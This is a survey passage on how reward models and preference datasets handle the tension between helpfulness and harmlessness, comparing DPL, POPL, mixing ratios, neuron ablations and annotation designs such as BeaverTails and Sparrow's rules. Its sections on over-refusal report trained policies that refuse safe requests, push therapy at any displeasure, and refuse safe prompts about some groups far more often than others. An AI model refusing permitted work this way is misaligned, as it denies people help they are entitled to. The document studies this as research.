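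The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 187 pairs of existing chatbot responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with the annotator on Anthropic's helpfulness test comparisons.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, later reported results for a different method, POPL, alongside the same figures. POPL keeps a set of reward functions, starting with random candidates. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them one at a time, discarding the candidates that get each one wrong unless all the remaining candidates do. The survivor enters the next set, and the process repeats with new shuffles and small random changes. When two comparisons contradict each other, the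 one that comes first in the shuffle takes precedence, so different shuffles favour different criteria. A response's score is the average of the scores from the final set or, in the cautious version, their 10th percentile.

| Method | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
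| Single score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve, mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical, mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| POPL, average | Combined | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, low quantile | Combined | 15.0% | 65.7% |

In the single-score rows, a reward model trained only on harmlessness almost never preferred the jailbroken response, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on the combined labels gave a compromise that still preferred the harmful response in a quarter of cases.

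DPL reduced the jailbreak rate only with the penalty. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both versions did worse than the single score. The shoplifting example suggests a possible reason. The single score put the guided reply first, but a bell curve can match the 60% of judgements that put the instructions above the guided reply, and so give the instructions the higher mean. With the penalty, the categorical version cut the jailbreak rate from the single score's 25.1% to 13.4%, or from 47 pairs to 25, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The bell-curve version improved by nine pairs, which could be partly chance.

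Developers can also use DPL to look for signs that a dataset mixes criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of variation in utility that the visible text explains. In the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Developers can compare r² across datasets within the same version, but a single value doesn't prove mixing, since 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

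POPL lowered the jailbreak rate without any penalty, and its cautious version came close to the best DPL result. If Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the same 187 pairs, as the repeated figures suggest, the two best methods differ by only three pairs. The methods also used different quantiles, so the table doesn't show which is better. The difference in computation may matter more. POPL adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, while DPL needs a newly trained reward model.

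Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues mainly criticise DPL for estimating the spread separately for each response. DPL can show that two responses are both divisive, but not whether the same people object to both. Each of POPL's reward functions gives a consistent view across all responses. The researchers accept that this difference matters little when a model is judged one answer at a time, as here, and more in tasks with a sequence of steps.

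Neither group trained a chatbot on the reward model scores, so the jailbreak rates show which response the reward model would favour, not how often a finished assistant would comply. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to train separate reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness and then combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option and note that it requires knowing which criterion each label was based on.

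## Measured effects of pooled data on reward models and policies

The main experiments on mixed criteria combine comparisons that annotators made under separate instructions, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They therefore test the effect of merging the two criteria in the dataset and in the reward score, but not in an annotator's overall label.

Most of these measurements use Anthropic's data, where the request usually shows whether the label reflects helpfulness or harmlessness, so they cover an easier case than the Borda theorem does.

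### What mixing costs a reward model

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture held 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed. The reward models trained on a single criterion scored far below chance on the other criterion's test. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so these models must have learned to prefer responses that are worse by the other criterion. For instance, a reward model trained only on helpfulness learns to rank the shoplifting instructions above the flat refusal, which is the wrong order for harmlessness.

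The below-chance result doesn't appear in every study, since Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model scored at chance on helpfulness. In Anthropic's data, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also come from different kinds of request, so part of the failure may come from a model applying what it learned from recipes and history questions to requests for help with crime.

Mixtures avoided the collapse, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the weight λ on the harmlessness comparisons:

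total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

A reward model is well calibrated if the gaps between its scores accurately predict how often annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, while those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, meaning annotators preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores predicted. The error is small, but reinforcement learning uses these scores as its reward. If the gaps are too small, the penalty for drifting from the starting model has relatively more weight.

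In the same project, Bai and colleagues mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a third set, in which people had chosen the better of two summaries. Large reward models trained on all three sets predicted the summary choices as well as a model trained on summaries alone, and were no worse at predicting choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Pooling therefore harms performance when the tasks reward opposite behaviour, not merely because the tasks differ.

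### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined the conflict more closely in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* by training 54 reward models. They started from three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small models from 2025. They trained each on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, the harmlessness part, or both, using three random seeds for each combination. They tested the reward models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks.

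The clearest results come from XSTest, which combines unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words. A good reward model should score refusals higher on the unsafe prompts and answers higher on the safe ones.

| Training data | Correct on unsafe prompts | Correct on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

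The harmlessness-only models preferred refusals for almost every prompt, and the helpfulness-only models preferred answers for almost every prompt. Averaged over the two columns, each was right in about half the cases, which is no better than chance. The mixed models averaged 75%. They did worse than the better single-objective model in each column, which is the loss that Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise, but only they could distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

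To summarise the loss across tasks, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention:

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|,

where H, S and M are the sets of test cases that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models get right. A retention of 1 would mean that the mixed model gets right everything that at least one specialist gets right. The average was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary requests and 0.87 on refusing offensive ones, but fell to about 0.24 on adversarial tests of whether an answer follows the instruction. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that coarse behaviour survives joint training and finer judgement does not.

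The average retention figures are less alarming than they look. On XSTest, one specialist nearly always prefers refusing and the other nearly always prefers answering, so one of them is right in almost every case, and the mixed model would have to be right almost every time to match the two combined. If the mixed model's successes were unrelated to the specialists', its retention would equal its accuracy. The mixed models' average accuracy was about 50% on helpfulness tasks and 61% on harmlessness tasks, close to the retention figures, so retention adds little to what accuracy already shows.

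In the adversarial helpfulness tests, the worse answer looks more helpful than the better one. On one of these tests, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly in 74% of pairs and the helpfulness-only models in 23%. But the harmlessness-only models chose correctly in only 18% of the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests. A preference for whichever answer looks less helpful would explain both results, though Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the adversarial result as robustness to misleading answers.

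### Where the conflict sits inside the network

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict in individual neurons. For each reward model, they ranked neurons by average activation on its training comparisons and selected the top 10%. They then ablated these neurons (set their activations to zero) and measured accuracy again.

In the harmlessness-only models, ablating neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Neurons that improve accuracy on one criterion therefore tend to reduce it on the other.

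Many of the same neurons turned up for both criteria. The overlap between the helpfulness and harmlessness sets, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated three groups separately in the mixed models:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
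|---|---|---|
| Shared by both criteria | −10.00 points | −4.40 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.18 points | −0.76 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.00 points | −0.83 points |

The groups probably differ in size. If the two original sets are equally large, an overlap of 50% makes the shared group twice as big as either of the others. That explains some of the difference, but a drop of 10 points compared with 1.18 suggests that the shared neurons also matter more individually.

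A shared neuron could hold information used for both criteria, or it could function differently in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with activation patching. They copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from a helpfulness-only model and then from a harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions.

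On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The specialists' versions of these neurons therefore pulled the mixed model in opposite directions, which supports the idea that the criteria compete for the same parts of the network. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.039, too close to zero to show much, so the evidence for competition comes largely from eight harmlessness tasks.

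Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. A model that is right less often should be less confident, so this difference does not necessarily show weaker calibration, which is how Tanwar and Atanasova describe it. Bai and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual preferences is better evidence of miscalibration.

### Does the interference fade in larger models?

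Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Bai and colleagues' largest. Since Bai and colleagues found that bigger reward models handled mixed data better, the problem seen in the 2026 results may mostly disappear with scale.

Tanwar and Atanasova's own figures allow a partial check. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on.

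| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the drop in score from mixing shrinks from about 6 points to 4 and then to 1 as the models get larger. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, and its largest model has the largest drop. The mixed runs of GPT-2 large also varied most between seeds, so that model may have trained badly. The quality of the starting model may matter as well as its size.

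On XSTest, the mixed SmolLM2 models improved with size mainly on unsafe prompts, where accuracy rose from 70% to 90% and then 98%. On safe prompts, it rose only from 66% to 67% and then 68%, so the largest mixed model still preferred a refusal to a good answer about a third of the time. Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons barely reflects this weakness because few of them involve safe requests that sound dangerous.

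Evidence on stronger reward models is less direct. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models on more than 18,000 pairs of responses to real users' requests. Some were dedicated reward models, and others were general chatbots asked to pick the better response. The researchers ranked the top ten on helpfulness and on harmlessness and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. They take this as a sign of a trade-off.

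Restricting the sample to the top ten may create much of that pattern. A model with a mediocre score on helpfulness or harmlessness can reach the top ten overall only if its other score is high. Across all 19 models, ranking each by its average score on each criterion gives a correlation of about +0.7, so better reward models tend to be better at both. GPT-4o, which came first overall, was correct on 81.5% of helpfulness pairs and 81.4% of harmlessness pairs. The same calculation for the ten models with the highest overall scores gives a correlation of only about −0.2, so the strength of the negative result depends on how the models are ranked.

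Zhou and colleagues' results show that one model can judge both criteria well. But they did not control how these models were trained, so the results do not show how much pooling the data reduced accuracy. Some chatbots also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, which would lower their harmlessness scores regardless of pooling.

### From reward models to over-refusal

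Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help.

They traced the problem by scoring the policy separately on held-out requests from each dataset. The policy had gone too far on harmlessness, since its responses to attempts to provoke harm scored in the upper tail of the comparison data. It had not gone far enough on helpfulness, because its responses to requests for help still scored well within the normal range.

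Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score well on harmful requests by recognising and declining them, whereas being helpful takes a different skill for almost every request. The data also did little to teach the policy to do more than refuse. Annotators had continued each conversation with the more harmful reply, so later turns rarely contained a thoughtful response to a harmful request. They therefore marked harmful replies, such as shoplifting instructions, as worse, but seldom marked a thoughtful reply as better than a flat refusal.

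Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, though some later policies still showed traces of it. This changes how often the policy trains on each kind of request, but it cannot supply the missing examples of good replies.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* reports an outside audit that supports that diagnosis. Researchers read about 4,200 of the responses that Anthropic's data marks as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were preferred because the other response was worse. Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they would have to be far off for good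 examples to be common.

The auditors then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They applied it to three older language models, chosen because they had little earlier safety training. After training on helpfulness data alone, the policies refused about 0.1% of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on the full dataset, they refused between 16% and 34%. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose too, from at most 1.4% to between 44% and 63%.

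The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused reply could count as a refusal. This would be consistent with their finding that the model had simply failed in 44.5% of preferred responses. They also found that one policy refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing training prompts with such identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, which suggests that the policies had linked some groups with harm.

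This experiment compares training with and without harmlessness data. It doesn't compare pooled training with training on two separate scores, and a separate harmlessness reward model would learn from the same poor examples. But keeping the scores separate makes the problem easier to see and correct. Bai and colleagues, for example, could find the imbalance only because they knew which prompts came from which dataset.

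### How much depends on the proportions

A larger experiment separates the effect of pooling the data from the effect of the proportions used. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train policies with seven billion parameters. The helpfulness comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and the harmlessness comparisons came from Peking University. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, which here tests the policy's own answers, and on Toxigen, which tests whether the policy avoids toxic text. Higher scores are better on both.

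| Training | AlpacaEval | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.64% | 51.60% |
| Helpfulness only | 17.59% | 36.10% |
| Harmlessness only | 6.66% | 100.00% |
| Pooled, all data weighted equally | 6.90% | 99.99% |
| Pooled, equal sampling from each dataset | 15.51% | 99.93% |
| Pooled, adaptive sampling | 16.88% | 99.99% |

Simply combining the datasets eliminated the gain in helpfulness and left the policy's AlpacaEval score below its starting point. Drawing equally from each dataset restored most of the gain with almost no loss on Toxigen. Both policies used pooled comparisons, so the large difference between them comes from the proportions. However, Toxigen is a narrow measure of harmlessness. A policy that refused too often could still score close to 100%, and neither test measures refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous.

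Equal sampling does not always help. When Corrado and colleagues used different helpfulness data and added a coding dataset, accuracy on one programming test was 27.7% with equal sampling, compared with 50% with simple pooling. The right proportions depend on how hard each task is to learn as well as on how much data there is.

The adaptive method sets the dataset proportions during training. It first trains one specialist policy on each dataset and records its loss on every comparison. It then trains the combined policy, drawing more comparisons from whichever dataset has the largest gap between the combined policy's loss and the specialist's. Once the combined policy matches the specialist on a comparison, that comparison stops contributing to training. With helpfulness and harmlessness data, this brought the policy within a point of the helpfulness specialist on AlpacaEval. The method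 takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO and requires a record of which dataset each comparison came from.

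## Ways of collecting the two judgements separately

A developer who wants separate labels can collect helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in separate tasks, ask about both criteria on the same pair of responses, or divide harmlessness into narrower questions. The choice limits what the developer can learn from the labels later, because they can identify a pair on which the two criteria conflict only if somebody has judged that pair on both.

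### A separate task for each criterion

Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of judgement in separate conversations. In a helpfulness session, the worker asked a model for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document or talking through a plan. In a red-teaming session, the worker tried to make the model use toxic language or assist with something like a bank robbery. The screen was nearly the same in both. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies, chose one, marked how strong that choice was, and continued the conversation from it. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. The researchers dropped those with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight.

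In helpfulness sessions, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming sessions they chose the more harmful one, so training treats the chosen reply as the worse of the two. The researchers wanted workers to be able to pursue an attack as far as possible, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. This left few examples of good replies to harmful requests, so they advised other developers to have workers steer conversations in the better direction.

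Suppose a worker in a red-teaming session asks how to shoplift and sees two replies, one giving instructions and one flatly refusing. The worker selects the instructions as the more harmful reply, so the dataset records that the refusal was less harmful. It does not record that the instructions were more helpful. To get that label, someone in a helpfulness session would have to judge the same pair, but workers there write their own requests and see different replies. Each pair is therefore labelled on only one criterion.

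The two tasks did not fully separate the criteria. The longer instructions for helpfulness sessions said that the model should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A worker following them would probably mark the refusal as the more helpful reply to the shoplifter. Honesty counted in both tasks. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and in a later message to their regular workers they suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful when red-teaming. In the same message, they encouraged these workers to use helpfulness sessions for requests that only sound bad, such as rewriting an angry email full of curses to be friendly, so that the data would distinguish the criteria more precisely.

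Separate tasks also let one dataset grow without the other. The first batch had almost equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the second, workers compared replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several candidates, usually 16. That batch added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third used replies from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and it added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons. The final totals were 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

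### Two rankings of the same responses

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues asked annotators to judge the same responses on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They started with more than 28,000 prompts that other researchers had collected for red-teaming, many of them from Anthropic, and kept only the opening question of each conversation. They then used Alpaca-7B to generate several responses to each question, with settings that encouraged variety. In the smaller version of the dataset, about three-quarters of the prompts had three responses and a fifth had six.

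Annotation has two stages. In the first, an annotator reads a question with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and theft. The response gets the label "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, an annotator sees the question with all its responses and their safety labels, and ranks the responses once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

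The shoplifting instructions fail the first stage under "Financial crime, property crime, theft", where the annotators' guide lists pickpocketing and bag theft. They may also fail the category for violence and abetting crime, which covers teaching criminal methods, but failing one category is enough. The flat refusal passes every category. The guided reply also passes because, although it discusses theft, it removes the risk in the question.

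In the harmlessness ranking, safe responses must rank above unsafe ones, so the instructions come last. That decides two of the three pairs, and the annotator only has to compare the flat refusal with the guided reply. The guided reply ranks first. Under the guide, the better response is the one that best removes the risk in the question without adding new risks. If two responses are close, the safer one has more objective evidence, a more neutral and balanced position, less legal risk and clearer wording.

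When ranking responses for helpfulness, annotators set aside correctness, law and morality and give priority to whether a response follows the instructions. A mediocre answer to the question asked therefore ranks above an excellent answer to a different question.

| Response | Category of harm | Safety label | Harmlessness rank | Helpfulness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Theft | Unsafe | 3 | 1 |
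| Flat refusal | None | Safe | 2 | 3 |
| Guided reply | None | Safe | 1 | 2 |

The guide allows ties only between completely equal responses, so an annotator who sees no difference in helpfulness between the refusal and the guided reply still has to rank one first. Annotators can express doubt in the confidence scores they give for both safety labels and rankings.

The finished dataset has two preferences for every pair, so a developer can find the conflict pairs by selecting those where the two preferences disagree. The safety labels add information that no ranking contains. If all three replies had given shoplifting instructions, one would still have ranked first for harmlessness, but all three would have been labelled "unsafe".

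This procedure depends heavily on the first stage. If an annotator wrongly marks the guided reply as unsafe, perhaps because it describes what shops do to thieves, that reply has to rank below the flat refusal. Annotators in the second stage can flag a label they think is wrong and rank the responses by the label they would have given. The researchers then review every comparison that involves a response with a flagged label.

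### Why the first version failed

In the project's first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had workers judge whether each response was safe and then rank the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, all in a single stage. Researchers and annotators disagreed so often about what made a response harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable, since a harmlessness ranking means little if the safety labels it relies on are wrong.

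They disagreed most about whether a factual error makes a response harmful, and about how an assistant should handle contested subjects such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers concluded that their criteria for harm had been too simple and replaced the single safety judgement with the 14 narrower checks.

Under the published guide, factual errors count as harmful only when they concern law, morality or personal safety. A false account of an election is therefore safe, but false reassurance about eating a large amount of salt is unsafe. The helpfulness ranking ignores correctness, so most factual errors affect neither ranking. On political subjects, a safe response is neutral and presents both sides.

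After the change, agreement between annotators and researchers in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers call the two-stage procedure a significant factor and say that a series of yes-or-no questions helped annotators understand what the researchers wanted. Practice and feedback probably helped too, since annotators and researchers met almost daily for part of that time.

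The gain came from breaking the judgement of harm into parts and settling it before the ranking began. The episode isn't evidence for separate labels, because the failed version had already asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who collected only overall labels might benefit from a similar checklist.

### Recruiting and checking annotators

Dai and colleagues used the same two-stage procedure for Safe RLHF, with three to six responses per prompt. They collected data in three rounds, using the newest version of their model to write the responses each time. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model themselves to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The labels therefore covered the kinds of mistakes the current model made, but each round needed new labels.

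A data-labelling company recruited the annotators. From about 200 candidates it kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers considered online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, both of which Bai and colleagues had used, but wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings.

Each batch of finished labels went first to the company's reviewers and then to the researchers, who checked at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked, and at least two researchers had to approve a rejection. They did not require complete agreement, partly because they could not afford it and partly because it could have introduced more of their own biases. The same threshold was hard to meet in BeaverTails, where Ji and colleagues rejected every batch during the failed first two weeks.

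Bai and colleagues could not easily have checked their data this way. A common method is to mix in test items for which researchers have already chosen the right answer, but in an open-ended conversation every worker creates different items. They tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so the scores partly measured the difficulty of the conversation. The two-stage procedure uses fixed prompts and responses, so several people can judge the same item.

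Separate criteria spare annotators from weighing helpfulness against harmlessness, but they also need more explanation. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that annotators could struggle to understand criteria that had been "artificially decoupled". For example, people don't normally call a good plan for a robbery helpful, and annotators have to learn to do so. The researchers wrote one guide to the categories of harm and another to the difference between the two rankings.

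### Grading how severe the harm is

A safety label doesn't distinguish shoplifting tips from a plan for a massacre. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a severity grade. Minor harm has a slight effect that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and requires the authorities or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The dataset also replaces the 14 categories with 19 and contains about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, and the researchers had them produce prompts of increasing severity for each category.

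The annotators' guide includes an example similar to the shoplifting one. A user asks what they could take from a convenience store without anyone noticing, and the response suggests snacks and drinks and advises hiding them in clothing. The guide marks the response as unsafe, but its severity is less clear. Under economic crime, the examples of minor harm include leaving a restaurant without paying, which is similar in scale. But the general definition of minor harm excludes breaking the law, so an annotator has to decide whether to follow the restaurant example or the definition.

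Severity grades are most useful for comparing two unsafe responses. In one of the guide's examples, a user wants to protest against the government. One response plans an armed overthrow, while the other suggests inflammatory posts and a demonstration. The first is graded severe and the second moderate, so the second ranks as more harmless. Annotators still rank responses that share a grade, because one is usually safer than the other.

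Annotators gave each pair an overall label as well as separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset has 166,800 items of preference data. Because the same pairs have both kinds of label, researchers can test the effect of separating the judgements without changing the prompts and responses.

PKU-SafeRLHF defines helpfulness differently from BeaverTails, although the same research group produced both datasets. Its annotators put accuracy first, followed by how informative the response is and how well it follows the user's instructions, whereas BeaverTails annotators ignored correctness. In one published PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Annotators preferred a response that warns of the legal consequences and suggests a lawyer, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the BeaverTails guide, the other response, a workable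 bribery plan, would probably have been judged more helpful. A developer who merged the two sets of helpfulness labels would therefore be pooling different judgements again, because the comparisons were made under two definitions of helpfulness.

### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided the judgement further. To train Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answers questions in conversation, they broke the requirements for good dialogue into 23 plain-language rules and asked annotators about each rule separately. In a probing conversation, the annotator tried to get Sparrow to break a single rule, then judged whether it had. Annotators compared responses in a separate preference task. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another on the judgements about rules.

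Suppose one rule forbids helping with crime, and the annotator asks how to shoplift. A reply that gives instructions breaks the rule, while the flat refusal and the guided reply both follow it. The annotator doesn't have to weigh the crime against the user's wishes or decide whether the reply is harmful in general. But the rule doesn't distinguish between the two replies that follow it, so annotators have to rank those in the preference task. Unless they are told to ignore harm in that task, their labels can mix helpfulness and harmlessness again.

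Rules direct annotators' effort towards particular faults. If Sparrow rarely breaks a certain rule, a developer can assign more conversations to that rule and collect enough violations to learn from. However, an annotator who checks a reply only for threats does not judge whether it contains dangerous advice, so a reply that passes one rule may still be unsafe. The BeaverTails checklist is broader, since annotators check each response against all 14 categories, but it gives them no particular fault to look for.

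### What the designs cost

The table shows how many judgements each design needs for one pair of responses, with one annotator for each judgement.

| Design | Preferences | Judgements of single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks (Bai and colleagues) | One | None |
| Two rankings (Ji and colleagues, Dai and colleagues) | Two | Two safety labels, from 28 category checks |
| Severity grades (Ji, Hong and colleagues) | Three, including an overall label | Two safety labels, from 38 category checks, and a severity grade for each unsafe response |
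| Rules (Glaese and colleagues) | One, in a separate task | One rule per probing conversation |

Ranking more responses at once reduces the number of category checks needed per preference. With the BeaverTails procedure, three responses need 42 checks and give three pairs, or six preferences across the two criteria. Six responses need 84 checks but give 15 pairs and 30 preferences, so the checks per preference fall from 7 to 2.8. Those 30 preferences contain less information than 30 independent comparisons, because they all come from two rankings. Repeating the judgements requires more checks. In the larger version of BeaverTails, an average of 3.34 people labelled each response, which comes to about 4.7 million category checks.

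With separate tasks, a developer can use 100,000 preferences to label 100,000 pairs with one judgement each, rather than 50,000 pairs with both. This wider coverage may be more useful if the only aim is to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, since each model learns from only one kind of label. But no pair then has both labels, so the developer cannot count the conflict pairs. And if the two tasks attract different requests, as they did at Anthropic, the helpfulness model is trained on few harmful requests and has to extrapolate when scoring answers to them.

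### Handing the judgement of harm to a model

Ji, Hong and colleagues decided to use GPT-4 because checking by human inspectors had become the main bottleneck in the BeaverTails project. Each additional inspector needed frequent contact with the researchers, and even well-trained annotators had labelled inconsistently.

PKU-SafeRLHF uses GPT-4 both to advise annotators and to check their labels. GPT-4 first reads the question, the response and the definitions of harm, then recommends labels and explains them. The annotator compares this analysis with the original text and makes the final choice. GPT-4 then inspects 20% of each batch, and the batch goes back for relabelling if less than 80% of that sample passes. A human team then samples 10% and requires at least 85% to pass, and the researchers check a final 5–10% to a similar standard.

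GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which supports its use as an inspector. But GPT-4 also makes suggestions to the annotators, so if an annotator accepts a mistaken one, GPT-4 is likely to approve the resulting label later. The human checks can catch such errors, but they cover only a small part of each batch.

A developer can also train a model to make the safety judgement in place of annotators. Ji, Hong and colleagues used their labels to train a classifier that separates safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy and assigns severity with 85% accuracy. Such a classifier can label more responses for very little money, but it also learns the annotators' systematic mistakes.

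Some laboratories went further and had models judge harm from written rules. In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a language model uses written principles to judge which response is less harmful, while people still compare responses for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 technical report, disclosed using rule-based reward models in safety training. These are GPT-4 classifiers that judge a response against a rubric written by people. Neither example shows how much of the harmlessness labelling people still do at these companies in 2026.

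Harmlessness suits AI grading because a company can write down much of what it wants a model to refuse. Written rules also make labels easier to update. If a developer decides that deflecting a harmful remark no longer counts as safe, an AI grader can relabel the whole dataset under the new rule, whereas human annotators would have to read the responses again. But if the rules have a gap, the grader will handle it the same way in every response, and the developer may not notice it. Human annotators may interpret the gap differently, and their disagreement gives the developer a reason to review the rule.

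## How reliable the separate labels are, and what they leave out

Dai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people label more consistently when they judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They took the responses from the first round of Safe RLHF and had crowdworkers give one overall preference for each pair. They report that the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Two crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on "safety" when the labels were separate. "Safety" here presumably means the harmlessness ranking.

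The researchers also inspected a 10% sample and agreed with fewer than 80% of the overall labels on average, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers accepted a batch of separate labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of it. Lack of practice may also have lowered approval of the overall labels, since that task was newly introduced. In the BeaverTails project, approval of separate labels took two months to reach about 90%.

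### Reading agreement against chance

Two people who choose between two responses by flipping coins will agree half the time. An agreement rate of 61.65% is therefore less than 12 points better than guessing. A simple correction shows how far a team has moved from guessing towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (agreement − 50%) / 50%.

The table applies it to Safe RLHF and the larger version of BeaverTails, for which Ji and colleagues report agreement on the two rankings and the safety label.

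| Data | Judgement | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Overall label | 61.65% | 23% |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness ranking | 69.00% | 38% |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness ranking | 66.53% | 33% |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness ranking | 62.39% | 25% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness ranking | 60.91% | 22% |
| BeaverTails | Safety label | 81.68% | 63% |

(Chance agreement on the safety label is slightly above 50%, because annotators marked 55% of responses unsafe, but the difference is too small to change the corrected figure.)

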